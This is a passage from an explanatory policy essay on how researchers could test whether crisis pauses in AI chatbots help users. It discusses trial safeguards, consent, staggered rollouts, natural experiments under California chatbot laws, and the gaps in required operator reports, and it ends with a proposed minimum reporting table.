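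Trials in this field usually have an ethics board's approval, a public plan registered in advance, and a way to reach participants who may be in danger. *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* describes a trial that had all three, plus an independent three-member board to monitor safety. Staff promptly contacted participants who reported suicidal thoughts, trying up to three times in three days. Crisis Now reports that researchers let users of Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, keep talking during a crisis while a flashing button offered direct connections to 988 and other services. A member of the care team also called or texted them.

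These safeguards protect participants but also make the groups more alike. If staff call everyone at high risk, a pause has less opportunity to help or harm. A trial with such safeguards could therefore find no difference, even if a pause would matter on an app where nobody calls users at high risk.

Researchers who run follow-up surveys have to respond when the answers show that someone is in danger. Clinicians found only one Sona participant who was having suicidal thoughts at the time of contact. That person had not responded when clinicians tried to reach them a month earlier. The 30-day questionnaire triggered another alert, and this time the person answered text messages and described concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. Researchers who ask about distress an hour after a 3 a.m. pause need someone on duty to read the answers.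 Sona's clinicians worked around the clock only on weekdays, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

People can't give meaningful consent in the middle of a crisis, so researchers should ask for it at sign-up. A line in the terms of service isn't enough. Some Sona participants were surprised when a clinician contacted them, though they remembered reading that this might happen, and one suggested a separate page before the sign-up button. Clear notice would also make some users more guarded, so people who consent may behave differently from those who don't. Children would need further protection, and requiring a parent's permission could exclude teenagers who are hiding their distress at home, so a first trial should probably enroll only adults.

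### Other ways to find out

Some designs give a pause to every user who qualifies. An operator could randomly vary the length of the pause, for example between 5, 20 and 60 minutes, as Norway's gambling operator did with its breaks. This could show whether longer pauses work better, but not whether any pause is better than none, because all three lengths might be equally useless.

Under AB 1988's human review, the length of pauses would vary even if researchers didn't set it. A user whose pause began when moderators were busy would wait longer than a similar user whose pause began an hour later, when they were less busy. Researchers could compare the two users if moderators reviewed chats in order, because the difference in waiting time would be unrelated to either person's condition. If moderators reviewed the most alarming chats first, the people who waited longest would also be those in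 the least danger.

A staggered rollout would suit a large operator, which could introduce the pause in a few randomly chosen states each month and compare them with states still waiting. The order should be random because an operator might otherwise start where crises were already rising. Users in the same state face similar conditions, and the analysis would need more people than the formula gives to account for this. Nine new state chatbot laws take effect in 2027 and could make the pause's effect harder to isolate. Researchers should also follow the flagged users themselves, because paused users would account for too few of a state's suicides to visibly change its total.

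People who opt in to a feature such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. OpenAI could instead randomly choose which users see a prompt to name a contact, then compare everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of reviewing alerts in under an hour, but the company doesn't appear to have published what happens after a notification.

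From July 2027, researchers could use Adam's Law as a natural experiment by comparing users just under 18 with users just over, because the law's default time limits end when a user turns 18. But several other protections end at the same birthday, and the time limits apply whatever a user says, so the comparison would provide better evidence about shorter chats than about crisis pauses.

AB 1988 would have made the most informative trial illegal in California, because an operator would have had to pause everyone who triggered a second flag. CCIA complained that the bill could stop operators from adapting to new evidence, but the bill could also have stopped them from producing that evidence. A future bill could fix this by exempting trials approved by an ethics board, provided the operator publishes the results.

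### What the required reports can show

SB 243's annual count of crisis referrals will provide almost no evidence of benefit. Since all 17 chatbots in the October test made referrals every time, the count will mainly reflect how many users an operator has and how sensitive its detector is. Anthropic also displays its crisis banner for fiction about suicide, so its count would include people writing stories. Hanson raises the opposite concern, that the reports will be inaccurate if detectors miss passive suicidal thoughts.

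Operators can't fix the problem by adding better data to the report, because it "shall include only" the referral count and the operator's protocols, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*. An operator could publish outcomes separately, but the legislature would have to amend the section to require outcome reporting.

AB 1988's fuller reports would have exposed slow reviews, but not whether pausing helped. A drop in repeat crisis expressions after operators introduced pauses could mean that users had recovered, moved to another chatbot, or learned to avoid the words that triggered a pause.

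Adam's Law adds requirements for independent audits and incident reports to the Attorney General, according to the California State Senate. The text that GovBuddy reprints defines an audit as an assessment of the controls an operator needs to comply with the law, so an operator could pass without knowing how its users fared. Incident reports may reveal dangerous failures, but they will miss people who were helped or harmed without anyone noticing.

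A minimum useful report would contain:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Total users, users flagged and users paused | Gives rates, and stops one person's repeated flags from looking like many people |
| Share of flags that moderators judged mistaken | Shows how many people the pause affected unnecessarily |
| Typical and longest waits for review, by time of day | Reveals understaffing at night |
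| Users who reached human help within 24 hours | Tests the main purpose of the referral |
| Users who returned within a week, and users flagged again | Shows whether people came back, and in what state |
| Distress and self-harm in a follow-up survey, with the response rate | Comes closest to measuring harm |
| Known deaths and serious injuries | Identifies cases that need investigation |
| All of the above for a randomly chosen comparison group | Makes it possible to tell what the pause changed |

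Operators could report totals without identifying anyone, as long as they combined very small categories.

Of these items, legislators are most likely to leave out the comparison group, but without it the others can't show whether pausing works. The group doesn't need to be large. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million weekly users, the operator would pause about 1,300 people a week if few people were falsely flagged more than once. If it randomly gave a tenth of them the improved referral without a pause, the comparison group would reach 1,090 people in about two months, or somewhat longer if the same users kept being flagged.
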